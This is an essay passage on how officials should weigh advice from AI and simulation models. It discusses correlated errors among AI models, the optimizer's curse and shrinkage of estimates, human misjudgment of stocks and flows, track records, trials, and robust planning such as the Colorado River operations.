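A correlation of about 0.2 is typical of human forecasters. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found an average correlation of 0.39 when nine AI models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences were logically related. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs, which would almost never happen if their mistakes were independent. By Kohli's calculation, the nine votes contained about as much information as two independent ones.

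The 0.77 comes from *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026), in which three models from different companies forecast 568 events. The figure probably overstates the problem, because Spiro measured how far each forecast was from the outcome, so an event nobody could have foreseen counts as a shared mistake. The models were also old.

However, newer models may be no more independent of one another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that the mistakes of the more accurate ones overlapped more. On one multiple-choice test, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time on average, compared with the one-third expected from random guessing.

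Asking models from different developers may reduce this problem only slightly. In Gorbett and colleagues' tests, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 by one method of reading their judgments, but the models accepted the same false claim almost as often, 8.9 percent of the time instead of 9.8.

Evidence from forecasting is more encouraging. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) looked for the best combination of five AI forecasts on 113 questions and found that it drew on four different models. Removing Grok 4 worsened the combined forecast most, although it was only third best on its own, because its forecasts were less like the others'. The models in that study were about equally accurate, so adding an unusual one didn't mean adding a much less accurate one. A second advisor is therefore worth consulting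 if it is roughly as good as the first and often disagrees with it.

Officials can catch some shared mistakes without knowing the right answer. Gorbett and colleagues put a claim and its opposite to each model separately. If two models accept both statements, they share a mistake, because one of the statements is false. An official could ask two advisors whether a housing programme would raise unemployment, then ask each in a fresh conversation whether it would not. Advisors that consistently support the false statement will still pass this test.

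Agreement between simulation models should likewise count for less when the models are related. The Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium's *Science Brief 42* (2024) describes a study that sorted 167 climate models into 14 families by shared ancestry, which often included shared code. Three families supplied about 70 percent of the models in the latest international collection. When the researchers gave less weight to each model in a large family, the estimated warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide fell by about 0.25°C. Forrester's world model and the model used in *The Limits to Growth* both implied that growth must stop, but they should count as little more than one result because the same group built both on much the same assumptions.

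### Why the best-looking policy disappoints

Advice often reaches an official because it came top of a list. Suppose an AI system estimates the effects of 100 policies. The true effects vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1, and so do the random errors in the estimates. The highest estimate will average about 3.5, but the true effect of that policy will average only about 1.8. A policy usually comes top partly because it is good and partly because random error raised its estimate, so its true effect will usually be smaller than estimated.

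The option with the highest estimated value tends to be overestimated, even when the individual estimates are unbiased. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in 2006. If three options all have a true value of zero and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate averages 0.85. With 30 options, the average is about 2, according to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

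Smith and Winkler, who discovered the optimizer's curse, at first underestimated its size. They reported an average disappointment of 0.22 when the options' true values lay one standard deviation apart. After an outside consultant noticed a mistake in their simulation, *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) raised the figure to 0.54.

The remedy is to shrink each estimate towards the average for policies of its kind. If that average is zero,

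expected true effect = estimate × V / (V + E)

where V is the variance of the true effects (the standard deviation squared) and E is the variance of the errors. With 100 policies and a V of 1, the results are as follows.

| Standard deviation of the errors | Average top estimate | Average true effect of that policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 5.6 | 1.1 |

When the estimates are least accurate, the winning policy has the highest estimated effect and the lowest true effect. Searching more policies also widens the gap between the two. With errors of 1, searching 10,000 policies instead of 100 raises the winner's true effect to 2.7 but its estimated effect to 5.4. The wider search is still worth doing, as long as the budget doesn't assume an effect of 5.4.

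If every estimate is equally uncertain, shrinking the estimates doesn't change their ranking, and the top policy is still the best choice. But surprising policies are often untried, so their estimates are less certain. Suppose a familiar policy has an estimate of 2 with a standard error of 0.5, and a surprising one has an estimate of 3 with a standard error of 2. After shrinking, the estimates are 1.6 for the familiar policy and 0.6 for the surprising one. This greater uncertainty is a good reason to discount surprising advice more heavily, and it doesn't depend on whether anyone finds the advice strange.

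### The case for listening

An official who rejects all surprising advice gets very little from an advisor. Advice that matches her plans may reassure her, but it doesn't change what she does. Nearly all of an advisor's value comes from cases where it is right and she would have been wrong.

People make predictable mistakes about systems with stocks and flows. Cronin and colleagues give the example of greenhouse gases, which people were emitting in 2008 about twice as fast as nature removed them. If emissions are 100 units a year and removals are 50, the atmosphere still gains 25 units a year after emissions are cut to 75. Most adults in earlier experiments thought the amount in the atmosphere would fall when emissions fell. An official who trusted that intuition would reject correct advice on climate change, one of the most important issues she faces.

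People can also misjudge which direction a change should go. More than 270 business students and executives ran companies in a simulated market, and they often moved their prices the wrong way. If informed people behave like this on policy, surprise should count in favour of advice. For example, if they oppose 60 percent of helpful policies and only 40 percent of unhelpful ones, their opposition multiplies the odds that a recommended policy helps by 1.5, which raises the probability from 31 percent to 40 percent.

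Intuition may be especially likely to be wrong about unsolved problems. Governments have often already adopted the obvious remedy where it works, so the remaining problems include many that it failed to solve.

Some researchers think the psychological evidence is weaker than it looks. *Stock-flow failure can be explained by task format* argues that the graphs and layout of the questions may hide what people understand. Fu and Gonzalez found that people improved with practice at the beer game, in which players manage stock in a supply chain with delays. But a housing minister doesn't get to run the same programme repeatedly, so their result is better evidence that training could help her than that her current judgment is sound.

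The case for listening to surprising advice is strongest where people make a known, demonstrable mistake, as in the greenhouse gas example, which anyone can check by subtraction. Nobody has shown that informed people are usually wrong about whether poor families move for cheap housing. If they are merely unreliable on that question, their objections deserve less weight, but that doesn't make Forrester's advice more likely to be right.

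A policy with a 31 percent chance of working is also worth trying on average if success would gain more than about 2.25 times what failure would lose. That can easily be true of small experiments with large possible benefits, but probably not of demolishing thousands of homes.

### What record would justify deference

Sometimes an official can't check an advisor's reasons, even with help from a debate between AI systems, and has to decide whether to trust the advisor based on its record. A useful record would consist of predictions about similar policies, made before the results were known. It would give separate results for cases where informed people had disagreed, because an advisor could do well overall by repeating common opinion.

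A ministry could need more than ten years to collect enough results even if each test gave a clear answer, and many don't. Sims, Anders and colleagues found in *Experimental education research* that the range of uncertainty in a typical education trial is 2.4 times as wide as the typical effect. A trial that estimated a typical effect of 0.10 would therefore have a range from about −0.02 to 0.22, so it couldn't rule out an effect of zero.

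Repeated predictions about the same policies are weaker evidence of a forecaster's accuracy than their number suggests. In *No Note Is an Island* (2026), AI models and 12 people predicted how policy changes would affect fact-checking by users of the Chinese social network Weibo. The 40 questions concerned only five policy changes and covered overlapping periods, so a forecaster who misjudged one change could get several answers wrong for the same reason.

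Aitchison and colleagues report that the best AI systems approach skilled human forecasters on questions such as whether Greenland would announce the date of an independence referendum within a few months. This is good evidence that these systems can follow the news and weigh probabilities. But a minister who wants to know how a tax would affect employment in eight years needs a comparison of two futures, one with the tax and one without, and nobody will observe both.

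### Acting before anyone knows

Before accepting or rejecting surprising advice, a policymaker can have other people rebuild the analysis or run its method on a case where they know the answer. Several countries have used algorithms to choose which cities refugees should live in, and published studies estimated that this would raise employment by 22 to 75 percent. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) tested the published method on artificial refugees for whom no method of placement could do better than random assignment, and it still produced an estimated gain of about 60 percent.

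The method went wrong because it used predictions both to choose the placements and to estimate how well they would work, so errors that made a placement look good also inflated its estimated results. Using separate data for the two steps doesn't reliably solve this. In one leading journal, 53 of the 55 papers that reported gains from such methods relied on this kind of evaluation.

The test left open the possibility that matching refugees to cities helps. After the critics shared their argument, one of the original teams produced new estimates that didn't depend on the predictive model, and these supported real gains. An official who asks for a check like this may get a better reason to follow the advice. But she can't get such a check if the modellers kept poor records, as Ridker's team did for the population commission, or if the advice comes from a company's language model that outsiders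 can't rebuild. She also gains little if the people rebuilding the model copy a false assumption.

An easier approach is to look for the single assumption that would reverse the recommendation. In the New York welfare model, that assumption was that overloaded services send more families back to welfare. The 31 percent can be tested the same way. If the advisor recommended fewer than about 9 percent of unhelpful policies instead of 20 percent, its recommendations would be more likely right than wrong, so how often it recommends unhelpful policies is worth investigating first. Nobody may be able to find the crucial assumption in a huge model, and sometimes the advice changes only when several assumptions change together. A language model can suggest assumptions to test, but its advice may not depend on the ones it lists.

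Trials provide new evidence instead of another opinion. Suppose a trial detects 80 percent of helpful policies and gives false positives for 5 percent of the others. A success raises the chance that a recommended policy helps from 31 percent to 88 percent, far more than a second advisor could. A failure lowers it to 9 percent. If the trial is so small that it detects only 30 percent of helpful policies, a failure lowers the chance only to 25 percent, and officials who abandon the policy because of it overestimate how much they have learned.

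For seven months in 2006, Stockholm ran an easily reversible trial that charged drivers to enter or leave the city centre, although most residents had opposed the idea. Traffic across the boundary fell by about a fifth and rose again when the charge stopped. Residents then voted narrowly to bring it back. Because the charge applied to the whole centre, the trial showed how all its drivers reacted, but seven months was too short to show whether people would move house or change jobs.

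Trials that compare individuals can miss effects on everyone else. Straight Talk on Evidence reports that job training raised adults' earnings by 5 to 10 percent in a national randomised trial in America, but the comparison couldn't show whether trainees had taken jobs that other people would otherwise have got. Forrester's warnings concern this kind of effect, so testing them properly would mean comparing whole cities for years. A trial is also a poor option when the policy is hard to undo. Demolishing a neighbourhood is much harder to reverse than a road charge, which a city can stop overnight.

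If nobody can settle which model is right, an official can look for a policy that does acceptably well under all the competing models. Repairing old homes and keeping industrial land for employers, as Lowell did, would probably do little harm whether Forrester or his critics were right about cheap housing.

The US government recently took this approach to the Colorado River, which supplies about 40 million people. The rules for its reservoirs expire in 2026, and nobody knows how dry the coming decades will be. Officials modelled 1,200 possible futures (McNeece, 2026, *Civil Servants Arrange Buffet for #ColoradoRiver Negotiators*) and compared options by how often the reservoirs stayed above chosen levels (ENR, *Reclamation Draft EIS Maps Post-2026 Operations for Colorado River Dams*). Officials can use this comparison without first agreeing on how likely each future is. In July 2026 the government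 chose a framework that lets it adjust the river's operation over ten years (Interior Department, 2026, *Reclamation Publishes Final Environmental Impact Statement for Future Colorado River Operations*).

The method has limits even with so many futures. If the river model left out something important, all the futures would be misleading in the same way. Sometimes no option is tolerable in every future. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Post-2026 Colorado River Reservoir Operations DEIS* (2026) warns that in the driest futures, even unprecedented cuts in water use may not stop the reservoirs from falling.
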